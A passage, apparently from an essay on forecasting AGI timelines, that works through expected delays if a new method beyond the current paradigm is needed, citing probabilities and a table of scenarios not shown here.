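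The chance of a long wait depends heavily on whether today's method is sufficient, but the median does not, as long as the next shift would be enough by itself. If a shift is required, the average wait is nine years, so the eight-year forecast is too early on average, even though AGI will arrive within eight years more often than not. Under Alexander's rule, a required shift as large as the Transformer would have a median wait of nine years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81 years.

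If companies already have a working replacement, as Alexander expects, the delay in the last row nearly disappears and AGI arrives in about eight years. If they have to discover one, the delay could be very long. In this case, the forecast depends more on the assumption that companies can recover within months than on the exact rate at which progress resumes.

Whether the forecast is too early or too late depends on the condition in Yudkowsky's dilemma, which is whether the present method could reach AGI at all. If the forecaster considers only the first two rows of the table, her eight-year forecast is too late on average when she gives today's method more than about a 43% chance of being sufficient, and too early when she gives it less. Even if she gives it an 80% chance, she should allow an 8% chance that AGI takes longer than eight years.
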